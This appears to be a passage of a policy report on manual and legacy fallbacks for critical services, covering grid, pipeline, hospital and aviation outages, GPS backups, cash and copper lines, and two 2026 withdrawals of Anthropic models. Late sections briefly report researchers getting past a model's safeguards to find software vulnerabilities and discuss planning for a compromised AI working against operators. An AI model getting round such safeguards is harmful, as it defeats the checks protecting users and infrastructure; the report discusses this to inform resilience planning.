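| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of substations | Breakers that crews could work by hand | About 3 hours at one company | None for the customers cut off, until crews reconnected them | More than 2 months, with constraints |
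| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computers across the company | Plant machinery | Began the same day; over a week in Building Systems | Near normal in four areas; from almost nothing to 80% in the fifth after a week | More than 2 weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Business computers, then the pipeline as a precaution | Pumps and valves | About 3 days for one line | Roughly a tenth of deliveries | 5 days until the restart |
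| Irish health service, 2021 | Nearly all computer systems | Staff, wards and much medical equipment | Began the same day | Emergency care; up to 80% fewer appointments in some areas | Up to 4 months |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Other computers, telephones and paper | Varied by organisation | Varied; Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights | Hours to more than a week |
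| FAA, 2026 | Some radio and radar feeds | Other frequencies and feeds | None for ordinary departures | Flights already in the air; emergency and military flights | 4 hours 45 minutes |

The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours but still did not have all their normal tools two months later. Their handover time looks excellent, but it is little evidence that they could have carried on that way for years, as an operator that withdraws AI permanently would have to.

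### Stopping safely and carrying on

The FAA did not try to run ordinary traffic by hand. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio's *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026) describes the backups for a communications failure: pilots can talk to each other by radio, onboard equipment shows nearby aircraft, and a tower can signal with coloured lights. These backups help aircraft land safely, but they cannot support thousands of new departures.

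Colonial also stopped, then built up a small manual service from nothing. Pipelines and airlines can stop briefly because most of the resulting harm comes from delay. A hospital cannot pause its emergency department for five hours, and a grid that stops has to go through a black start. For those services, a procedure for shutting down safely is no substitute for a fallback. A utility could easily confuse the two if its plan for losing an AI system ends with "move to a safe state", when the plan also has to specify who will keep the service running the next morning.

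### Equipment and the people who can work it

The quick recovery in Ukraine depended on having breakers that could be closed by hand on site and enough people to close them. Suppose ten crews each need an hour per substation, including the drive. They can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours. A utility could therefore cope well with losing automatic control in one district but struggle if a shared AI system failed in every district at once.

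Working manual equipment is of little use without people on site who know when to operate it. The attack on Colonial had not damaged its pumps and valves, but it still took three days to get one line running by hand. In 2022, the US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, alleging that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the fuel shortages. Poor planning may explain only part of the delay, because the company's priority was also to find out how far the attackers had got.

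Hydro is the best example of staff going back to an older way of working. The BBC reported in 2019 that retired employees returned to help at some plants. But experience of manual work cannot be the whole explanation, because Hydro's Building Systems unit stood almost still for a week while its smelters ran normally during the same attack. Building Systems supplies parts for windows, doors and façades, and its orders probably vary much more than those of a smelter, which makes similar metal every day. Its staff may have known how to make the parts but not which ones each customer had ordered.

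Control-room operators, too, need current information as well as skill. An operator may remember how to take a line out of service by telephone but be unable to do it safely without knowing which other lines are already out. The utility would need to keep a current copy of the outage list that staff can read without the AI, since training would not give them that information.

### What paper can and cannot replace

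The Irish hospitals were able to start with paper on the first day, and paper also kept the Hydro plants and English doctors' practices working. A paper system needs no electricity and cannot share a software fault with the system it replaces, so it is about as independent of AI as a fallback can be.

Although paper shortened the handover, the Irish recovery took the longest of the six cases. Paper did not speed up the repair of the computers, and some treatment could not run on paper at all. Radiotherapy machines need a digital plan of where to aim the beam and at what dose, so hospitals had to postpone treatment or send patients to private hospitals whose systems still worked. Staff also had to enter every handwritten note into the computer once the systems returned.

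Paper works least well when information changes faster than staff can record it, as Delta's outage shows. The airline had crews available, but the software that matched them to flights could not keep up with the changes that had built up during the outage. A clerk can write down where one pilot is, but when thousands of pilots and cabin crew are in the wrong cities, the list is out of date before anybody finishes it. Grid operators would have a similar problem scheduling generation. Staff can write a cautious schedule by hand for a quiet day, but on a day when plants keep failing they would need at least a conventional solver.

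### How far the fault spread, and how soon people understood it

A fault in one organisation should be easier to handle than one that affects many, because neighbouring organisations can help. Irish radiotherapy patients, for example, were transferred to other hospitals, but there would have been nowhere to send them if every hospital in the country had relied on the same system.

In these cases, how widely a fault spread was a poor guide to how quickly services recovered. The attackers in Ukraine hit three companies within half an hour of each other, yet crews restored power that evening. CrowdStrike's update disabled computers around the world, and many of its customers recovered in a day or two. The disruption at Hydro affected only that company but lasted for weeks.

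Recovery time seems to depend more on how soon people knew what was wrong and what they could still trust. In Ukraine, an open breaker was easy to see, and closing it restored power. CrowdStrike identified the faulty file within hours and published instructions for deleting it. The FAA's network stabilized once L3Harris had blocked the two sites that were sending the excess traffic. Hydro, Colonial and the HSE, by contrast, did not know which machines the attackers had reached. Hydro said it had to review and clean every computer and server in the company. Delta is again an exception, because it knew the cause on the first day but still took five days to recover from its backlog.

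This kind of uncertainty would be worse if an AI system had been advising staff or changing settings for months before anyone suspected it. Switching it off would take a minute, but checking every setting it had changed and every decision based on its advice could take as long as cleaning Hydro's computers. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA told operators to assume, when planning how to run or shut down safely, that the control system itself is working against them. The same assumption would suit a plan for withdrawing a compromised AI. Staff would need readings that the AI could not have altered, such as those field crews take from the meters.

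The FAA case also shows that making the change can itself be a risk. According to Bedford, an installation failed, and the technician came back and pushed it through without knowing why it had failed. The flood then spread from a backup line. A staged withdrawal has hold points to prevent this, but they work only if an unexplained failure stops the next step, even when the contractor is on site and behind schedule. The utility should also check that connecting the fallback cannot disturb the systems that are still running.

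### When the old way has been gone for ten years

These six cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they are not a representative sample. They leave out operators that lost their software for an afternoon and coped, which probably describes many of the 521 control-software events in NERC's records. They also leave out failures in which a company quietly lost business or data. The six cases therefore cannot show how likely a manual fallback is to work, and with so few of them, each of the factors above could be a coincidence.

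Staff also expected their computers to return, as in any outage. People will work double shifts for two weeks when they expect that, but none of the cases shows how long they would continue if the loss were permanent.

The most serious gap in these cases is that few of the services had gone long without working by hand. Many Irish hospitals still kept paper charts when they were attacked in 2021, so their staff were extending a current practice more than reviving a lost one. The Rotunda, a Dublin maternity hospital that had moved to electronic records in 2017, cancelled most outpatient visits on the day of the attack, except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. One hospital's experience on one day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with paper working best where staff have never fully stopped using it.

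A utility that has relied on AI for ten years would be further from its old methods than any of these organisations. In the earlier illustration, where 8 per cent of 100 operators leave each year, 43 to 45 remain after ten years, depending on when in each year people leave. If the workload has grown by 3 per cent a year, it is 34 per cent larger, and each remaining operator would have about three times as much work as before. If another 5 per cent a year lose the skill for lack of practice, only 26 or 27 can still do the job, and each would have about five times as much work.

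The other supports would weaken as well. Breakers may still have handles after ten years, since crews need them for maintenance, but old control panels may not survive a refit. Blank forms are easy to print, but they would leave out the solar farms and data centres connected since. A utility would also have adjusted its service to what the AI makes possible, with thinner reserves or more outages scheduled on the same day. In Ukraine, crews could restore supply by hand because people could still run the grid they switched back on. After ten years of relying on AI, a utility might first have to cut service to a level its staff could manage.

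## Older systems kept or scrapped as backup for newer ones

A utility has more choices if it plans its fallback while its old methods still work. Governments have had to decide whether to keep older navigation, money and telephone systems that were still running beside their replacements. The United States kept one older radio navigation system as a backup and scrapped another.

The replacement in that case was satellite navigation. Satellites such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast signals that a receiver uses to work out its position and the exact time. Ships and aircraft need the position, and telephone networks and stock exchanges need the time. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can jam them with noise or "spoof" them with false versions. Space weather can affect a whole continent at once. *FAA Navigation Programs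 Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a disturbance in the upper atmosphere stopped the FAA's system for correcting GPS signals from providing vertical guidance for landings anywhere in its service area.

A second satellite system offers only partial protection. When Europe's Galileo failed for most of a week in July 2019, few users noticed, because their receivers kept using GPS. But Galileo and GPS use similar signals, so one jammer or solar storm can affect both. Switching between them is a substitution, like switching to a second AI model. A ground-based system that sends different signals is a more independent backup.

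### The beacons that the FAA kept

A VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) is a ground beacon that pilots use to work out their direction from it. For decades, American airways ran from one VOR to the next. The FAA's *Proposed Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2011) counted 967 VORs, which cost more than $110 million a year to run. Over 80 per cent were past their economic life, and replacing them all would have cost more than $1 billion. The FAA proposed to keep a "minimum operational network" for GPS outages and close the rest by 2020.

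It sized the network by first deciding what service pilots would need. In an outage, a pilot anywhere in the 48 contiguous states should be able to pick up a VOR from 5,000 feet above the ground. The pilot should also be within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of an airport with an instrument approach that needs neither GPS nor radar. The final policy, the FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), describes how a working group turned this into a list of beacons:

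1. The group chose the airports. If two suitable ones were close together, it generally took the one whose approach needed fewer VORs.
2. It kept the VORs that other criteria required, such as those for military use, for ocean routes and for most airways through the western mountains.
3. It added more VORs to fill gaps in coverage at 5,000 feet.

The FAA could manage with fewer VOR beacons because it approved them for use at longer range. At 5,000 feet, the official range rose from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly tripled the area each beacon covered. Aircraft needed no new equipment. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) describes a plan to keep 594 VORs, close 302 and designate 194 airports.

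Lobbying also affected the size of the backup network. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says in *FAA begins decommissioning VORs* that the first proposals would have closed about 500 VORs. It says its arguments helped reduce that number to 308 and raise the number of airports from 145 to 189. Some rural areas in the West are still outside the 100-mile limit, according to AOPA's *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether*.

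The network is meant only to get pilots through the affected area or safely onto the ground. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots could take 50 minutes to reach the nearest designated airport, which might be far from its destination. Airliners have a better backup that calculates their position from their distances to several ground stations. Lawrence says the FAA is adding about 123 of these stations to improve coverage at the busiest airports. The FAA is therefore providing a fuller backup where an outage would disrupt the most traffic.

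Switching to the smaller network would save less than a third of the total running cost. The average VOR cost about $114,000 a year to run in 2011, so closing 302 would save roughly $34 million a year.

The FAA had closed only 215 of a planned 303 VORs by April 2026, when Lawrence reported that the programme would end in July for lack of money. More beacons will stay in service than planned, but most of the equipment is over 30 years old and the FAA has no contract to buy replacements. It could take parts from some VORs to repair others. Flight checks have also shown that some beacons cover less than expected. *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), an FAA paper, proposes shading the gaps on charts because the pattern is too complex for every pilot to work out. The FAA defined its minimum service well and early, but did not secure the money to deliver and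 maintain it.

VORs are still in everyday use. Aircraft without GPS may fly by VOR, though sometimes by a longer route, according to AOPA's *VOR Minimum Operational Network*. But private aircraft with corrected GPS need not carry any other means of navigation. The FAA advises pilots to practise VOR approaches without loading them into their GPS, presumably because the GPS would otherwise do the navigating.

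### Loran, scrapped and now being rebuilt

Loran was a network of powerful low-frequency radio stations on the ground. A receiver worked out its position by comparing the arrival times of pulses from several stations. At the height of the Cold War, Loran covered 70 per cent of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

The US Coast Guard switched off its Loran stations in February 2010. The government considered the system obsolete and expected to save $190 million over five years. But a panel led by Bradford Parkinson, who had directed the development of GPS, had unanimously recommended upgrading Loran to a more accurate version, eLoran, and keeping it as the national backup for GPS for 20 years. In 2018, Congress ordered a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if money was available, but the deadline passed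 without one.

Britain went further towards eLoran before giving it up. Its lighthouse authorities began a trial service for ships near several ports in 2014, then ended it in December 2015 because France and Norway were closing their stations. A receiver needs signals from at least three stations to fix its position, and Britain could not provide enough stations alone. One British station kept broadcasting the time. A utility could lose its fallback in the same way if it relies on a neighbour's engineers or on a shared training centre that the neighbour closes.

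Britain is now rebuilding the eLoran capacity it gave up. In November 2025, the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £71 million to begin a national eLoran programme. A UK government procurement notice gives target dates of the start of 2028 for initial service and 2030 for full service, 15 years after the trial ended. The network will have six fixed transmitter sites, according to *UK MOD moving on eLoran* by RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. Britain's defence ministry has also awarded a £6 million contract for a portable version, according to the UK government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech*.

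Other countries never stopped using Loran. Inside GNSS lists China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a proposal to establish eLoran in Canada.

The British eLoran design may depend on satellites for timing. The stations must keep very accurate time, which the government plans to send them by satellite from a national timing centre. The government's space strategy, excerpted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), says that Britain's navigation systems should be independent of each other and not vulnerable to the same threats. The time signal will not come from GPS, so jamming GPS should not affect it. But a severe solar storm might disrupt both GPS and the time signal, and eLoran would then work only as long as the stations could keep time themselves or receive it another way.

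### What a satellite-navigation outage would cost

The case for funding these backups rests largely on two estimates. RTI International, an American research institute, published one in 2019, and the consultancy London Economics published one for Britain in 2023. The last row of the table is a rough calculation based on national output around the time of each study.

| | RTI, United States | London Economics, Britain |
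|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 30 days | 1 day or 7 days |
| Estimated cost | About $30 billion, or $45 billion in the spring planting season | £1.4 billion for a day, £7.64 billion for a week |
| Average cost per day | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | £1.4 billion, or £1.1 billion over a week |
| Share of daily national output | About 2 to 3 per cent | About a sixth over a week |

RTI asked experts in ten industries how they would work without GPS, then estimated the value of the lost output and extra costs. Farming accounts for the higher figure because many American farmers steer their planting machinery by GPS. London Economics also worked sector by sector, and most of its total comes from road transport, shipping and the emergency services. It included losses that are not counted in national output, such as drivers' lost time and the harm from slower emergency responses.

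Relative to the size of the economy, the British estimate is several times the American one. Britain is unlikely to be that much more dependent on satellite navigation, so the gap probably reflects differences in what each study counted and assumed; RTI, for example, left out aviation. Neither study had a real national outage to check its figures against, and adding up separate sectors can miss failures that spread between them. Experts may also underestimate how quickly people improvise, or not know that some of their own equipment relies on GPS.

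Even so, the estimates are high enough that large errors might not change the decision. Britain's £71 million is 5 per cent of the estimated cost of a one-day outage. If the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, eLoran would have to prevent about half of one day's losses to recover the £71 million. But that sum pays only for the start of the programme, and the transmitters prevent no losses unless ships, telephone networks and other users also buy receivers. Neither estimate shows how much of the loss a given backup would prevent. Estimating the value of an AI fallback would require knowing both the cost of losing the AI and the share of that cost the fallback would avoid.

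### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Sweden and Norway acted to preserve cash after most people had stopped using it. In surveys by Sweden's central bank, about four in ten people had used cash for their latest purchase in 2010, compared with about one in ten in 2020. Since 2021, Sweden's largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3 per cent of the population is over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. Like the FAA's 100-mile rule, this rule sets a minimum level of service without requiring the old network to stay as it was.

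That law did not oblige shops to accept cash. In October 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in most staffed shops, although only about 3 per cent of shop payments were made that way. The government wanted people without digital payment tools to be able to buy things, and everyone to have an alternative if card payments failed.

Both governments could act late because notes, cash machines and tills were still in use, but the capacity of the cash system is limited. If cash handles 3 per cent of payments and cards stop working, cash payments would have to rise more than thirtyfold to replace them. Shops would run out of change, and there would not be enough vans to move the notes. Norway also requires banks to prepare for a surge in demand for cash when electronic systems fail. A control room that keeps two engineers in practice by giving them 3 per cent of the switching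 orders would also be short of capacity on the day it withdrew its AI.

### Copper telephone lines and their hidden users

Some VOR sites also carried weather broadcasts and radio links, which the FAA had to replace, move or discontinue. Copper telephone lines have many more secondary uses, including burglar alarms, lift telephones and the pendants that frail people press to call for help. A copper line also carries electricity from the telephone exchange, so a simple telephone works in a power cut, whereas the digital replacement needs a powered router in the home.

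British telephone companies planned to close the old network by December 2025. Some pendant alarms failed after their owners moved to digital lines, and in December 2023 the main companies agreed with the government to pause forced moves. The industry later postponed the closure to January 2027. The companies often did not know what customers had connected to their lines, so an inventory of the lines would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, an operator that retires the conventional system beneath its AI could cut off a tool in another department that still uses the old system's output.

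Ofcom, the British communications regulator, expects phone companies to provide a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour in a power cut, and to provide it free to customers who depend on their landline. An hour covers most short cuts, but a backup that only met this minimum would have run out early in the Spanish blackout of 2025.

### Who pays for idle capacity

The organisation that pays for a backup often gets little of the benefit. Closing Loran saved the Coast Guard money, while much of the added risk fell on telephone companies, farmers and others who relied on GPS. Each of them could reasonably have hoped somebody else would pay for the backup.

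Competition also makes fallbacks harder to keep, because a bank that keeps cash services in remote towns has higher costs than a rival that closes them. Sweden's law reduces this disadvantage by putting the same duty on all the largest banks, which can pass the cost on to their customers. Power companies are often local monopolies, so a regulator can let them recover the cost of a fallback through their charges. For a utility with a million customers, a fallback that costs $5 million a year would add $5 to each annual bill.

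Letting customers decide whether to have a backup is less reliable. In 2015, US regulators required telephone companies to offer backup batteries for home digital lines, but let them charge for the batteries. Customers who could not afford a battery, or did not realise they needed one, went without. If AI fallbacks were also optional, small water companies with little money might be the least likely to have them.

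A backup also has to be funded for as long as it is needed. The FAA's programme paid to close some VOR beacons but not to sustain the ones it kept, so it ended with fewer beacons and the same ageing equipment.

### The case against keeping a backup

Backups cost money every year and may never be needed. The United States has saved money so far by closing Loran, because GPS has not had a complete nationwide outage since. Keeping Loran would have cost $38 million a year by the government's estimate, and RTI's lower figure for the losses from a day without GPS is $1 billion. On those figures, keeping Loran would have been worthwhile only if it could prevent an average of at least 3.8 per cent of one day's losses each year. That would be easy to achieve if a national outage is likely, but difficult if one happens only once a century.

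Keeping older systems can also divert money from safer ones. Lawrence counts 4,985 published approaches that use corrected GPS and 1,290 that use the basic form of the older instrument landing system. The satellite approaches need no radio equipment at the airport, and most guide pilots down to the runway at a steady angle. Money spent on a rarely used VOR can't go to such improvements. Likewise, a utility that delays a better AI alarm system until it can afford a perfect fallback may have more outages in the meantime.

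A backup can also fail from disuse, and people who trust it may then be worse off than if they had known they had none. A pilot who flies into a gap in VOR coverage during a GPS outage is in that position.

These objections are strong against keeping a whole old system, but weaker against keeping a small part that delivers a defined minimum. The FAA accepted that it could not afford two full networks, so it planned to close about a third of its VOR beacons. A better backup would reduce the value of keeping the rest, which is a reason to review the decision when one becomes available, but not to close them all beforehand. In its 2011 proposal, the FAA said it would consider closing more VORs once it had selected an alternative to GPS and that alternative was available.

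## Two ordered withdrawals of AI in 2026

Twice in 2026, the US government ordered the removal of AI models that people were already using. Both orders concerned Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The first, in February, gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The second, in June, led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer the same day. Most users could move to another AI model, so both cases mainly show how people replace one model with another. They also show what people have to find, rebuild and relearn when they lose an AI system permanently or believe they have.

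### What the Pentagon used Claude for

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarized large amounts of raw information and was not connected to weapons. The nearest equivalent in a grid control room would be a system that informs staff but cannot open a breaker.

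Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir supplies for intelligence analysis and targeting. Many people in the Pentagon wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This arrangement ended in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders had also realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access.

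### Six months' notice, and who received it

On 27 February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* quotes Hegseth barring military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed this ban to work on defence contracts. Other agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was deeply embedded in classified systems, including some used in the war with Iran, as The Republic reported.

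Sources told Reuters that Claude remained in use during the Iran conflict after the blacklisting (Reuters, via Air Force Times). This was therefore the easier kind of withdrawal, in which the old system runs until its replacement is ready.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* traces the order through memos that the outlet obtained.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline |
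|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | Follows the department's directive |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 August to report their use, 1 September to end it |

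The final deadline moved back by about a month, but organisations further down the chain lost more time than that. The Air Force order, less than a page long, came out 49 days into the 180. The laboratory's letter followed on day 98 and gave contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and 54 days to remove them, because the laboratory wanted time for paperwork and contract changes before the department's deadline.

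Some contractors had heard from the laboratory earlier, and all of them could have read about the ban in February. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm were replacing Claude in their defence work within days. But a company that waited for written instructions could have had less than two of the seven months. If a regulator gave a utility six months to remove an AI system, the firms that maintain the utility's substations might get far less time, unless the order reached them directly.

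### Finding every use

The laboratory asked its contractors to look for Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. That was difficult because software companies often build on each other's services, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. If a contractor buys a document-search tool from a firm that sends queries to a second firm, and the second firm passes them to Claude, the contractor could honestly report that it does not use Anthropic's products.

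Companies reported their own use through an online form, so the inventory depended on what each company knew about its suppliers. Breaking Defense notes that producing an accurate list could be complex, even before anyone removed anything. A utility would have the same difficulty identifying AI inside purchased equipment, and it has less power than the Pentagon to make suppliers answer.

### Minutes to swap, months to rebuild

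Estimates of how long the replacement would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, because people were describing different parts of the job. Installing another model is quick, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

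Rebuilding what people had made with Claude also took work. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department faced losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Code that Claude wrote can keep running without Claude, but a workflow that sends requests to Claude needs a new model, and somebody has to check that the same prompts still produce usable answers.

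Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. People who work with a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worried that, early in the transition, users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A grid operator who knows that one model's forecasts are too low on public holidays could add a margin that the next model doesn't need, and miss that the new forecasts are too low in fog. The heaviest users would be the most exposed staff, since they have the most customised workflows to replace.

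According to an official cited by Reuters, staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, including searches of large datasets, by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is the closest either case came to a fallback without AI, but the official gave no figures for how much slower the work was or how much of it staff left undone.

For other work, manual methods may be too slow. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the software, and his comparison doesn't cover whether the faster plans are as good. But if the figures are even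 roughly right, the military would have had to plan far fewer strikes without AI, or take much longer to plan them.

### Staff who expected the order to be reversed

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. Contractors and staff told Reuters that they thought it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some delayed replacing it and were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to slow the phase-out, hoping for a settlement before the six months ended.

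Officials and contractors also had to decide whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. Keeping a way back is good practice in a staged withdrawal, but here it also gave people a reason to delay the early steps, since anyone who expected a reversal could see the work as wasted. They would probably have moved faster if they had believed Claude was dangerous.

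In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a risk and blocked the government-wide ban, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, citing the danger of overly restricted AI models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations.

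### How complete was the removal?

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other products.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the move was complete by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October, Sankar said on American television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no operational impact. The department was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which customers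 can run on their own machines.

Both speakers had reasons to describe the move as a success. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. Neither explained how the department measured progress, so the 90 per cent figure could refer to systems, users or requests. The last tenth might also contain the systems that were hardest to change. Outsiders cannot check the claim of no operational impact because the operations are secret.

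The speed is also hard to reconcile with Saunders's estimate. If certification normally takes 12 to 18 months, the department could not have moved 90 per cent of its classified work in just over six months without starting some approvals earlier or shortening them. Saunders may have been too pessimistic. But if officials cut back security checks to meet the deadline, the new systems may have weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and a count of completed moves would not reveal them.

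Accounts conflict on how good the replacements were. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since suppliers released new models in between. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the department's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so it does not measure the effect of the ban.

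### The models that disappeared in an evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how governments and companies interrupt AI systems, describes those partners as a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

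Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, and cites an Axios headline that put the time allowed at 90 minutes.

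Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Any American infrastructure company using Mythos lost access because of an order aimed at other people. A supplier could reduce this risk by verifying its critical customers in advance and serving them separately. Without such an arrangement, a utility cannot assume it will keep access when a legal order restricts only other users.

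The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem minor and objected to recalling a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its users all lost access at about the same time, a clear example of the common-mode loss that a shared supplier can cause.

Users could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. Nobody seems to have published figures on what people switched to, but they had used Fable for at most three days, so most could presumably return to whatever they had been using on 8 June. Software that called Fable by name would have needed a change of setting.

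The Mythos partners had no equivalent to turn to, if Anthropic is right that no other model was as effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They could continue their work with weaker models but would probably find fewer flaws. They too had used Mythos 5 for only three days, so they hardly had time to dismiss staff or abandon older methods.

### Bringing the models back

Access returned in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes:

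| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models again |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Users worldwide regain Fable 5 on Anthropic's own services |
| After 1 July | Customers who reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the worldwide return. Anthropic did not name the organisations approved on 26 June, but given the original partners, they probably included infrastructure companies. If so, trusted users with important work regained the less restricted model before the public regained the safer one, much as grid operators restore power to nuclear plants before most households. Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners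 at the end of June.

A utility that bought Fable through a cloud provider would also have waited longer to get it back than one that bought it directly. When a service reaches an AI model through several companies, each can delay the model's removal or return.

The restored Fable had a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. The service passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. This is a small version of the weaker-model fallback, applied automatically to one request at a time. A company that had tested its software with Fable on 10 June had reason to retest it in July, because some requests would now go to a different model.

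Perez points out that service was restored in steps that depended on evidence, and that existing legal rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this stage. A fix, a test and an outside approval came first, as they would in a well-planned return of control to an AI. But because the order was unpublished, customers could not know in advance what would end the suspension or how long it would last, and 19 days passed before most of them had Fable back.

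### Comparing the two

| | Pentagon phase-out | June suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier use | More than a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Notice | Six months, later seven | Reportedly 90 minutes |
| Replacement | Other suppliers' models, once approved for classified use | Older Claude models and competitors' models, already in service |
| Work without AI | Some tasks done in spreadsheets | None reported |
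| Result | About 90 per cent moved after six months, according to the Pentagon | Fable restored after 19 days with a stricter filter |

The Pentagon had a long time to adjust but much more to replace, while Fable's users had almost no notice but still had their older tools and habits. Because the cases differed in both notice and earlier use, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. Years of use followed by an order that takes effect the same evening would be more dangerous, but neither case involved that combination. The civilian agencies that had to stop using Claude at once in February may have come closer, but there is little public information about how they managed.

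Both cases would also have gone differently if the order had covered every supplier. Within hours of Anthropic being formally blacklisted, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks. The deal helped because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, although OpenAI soon added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. If the Pentagon had instead been responding to a fault common to all large language models, OpenAI's models would not have helped, and the department would have had to rely on spreadsheets and the staff who still knew how to use them.

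In the June case, Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had, and that every model it tried could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. The company cited this as evidence that the recall was unjustified. But if the government was right to worry about that ability, users who substituted those models still had access to it.

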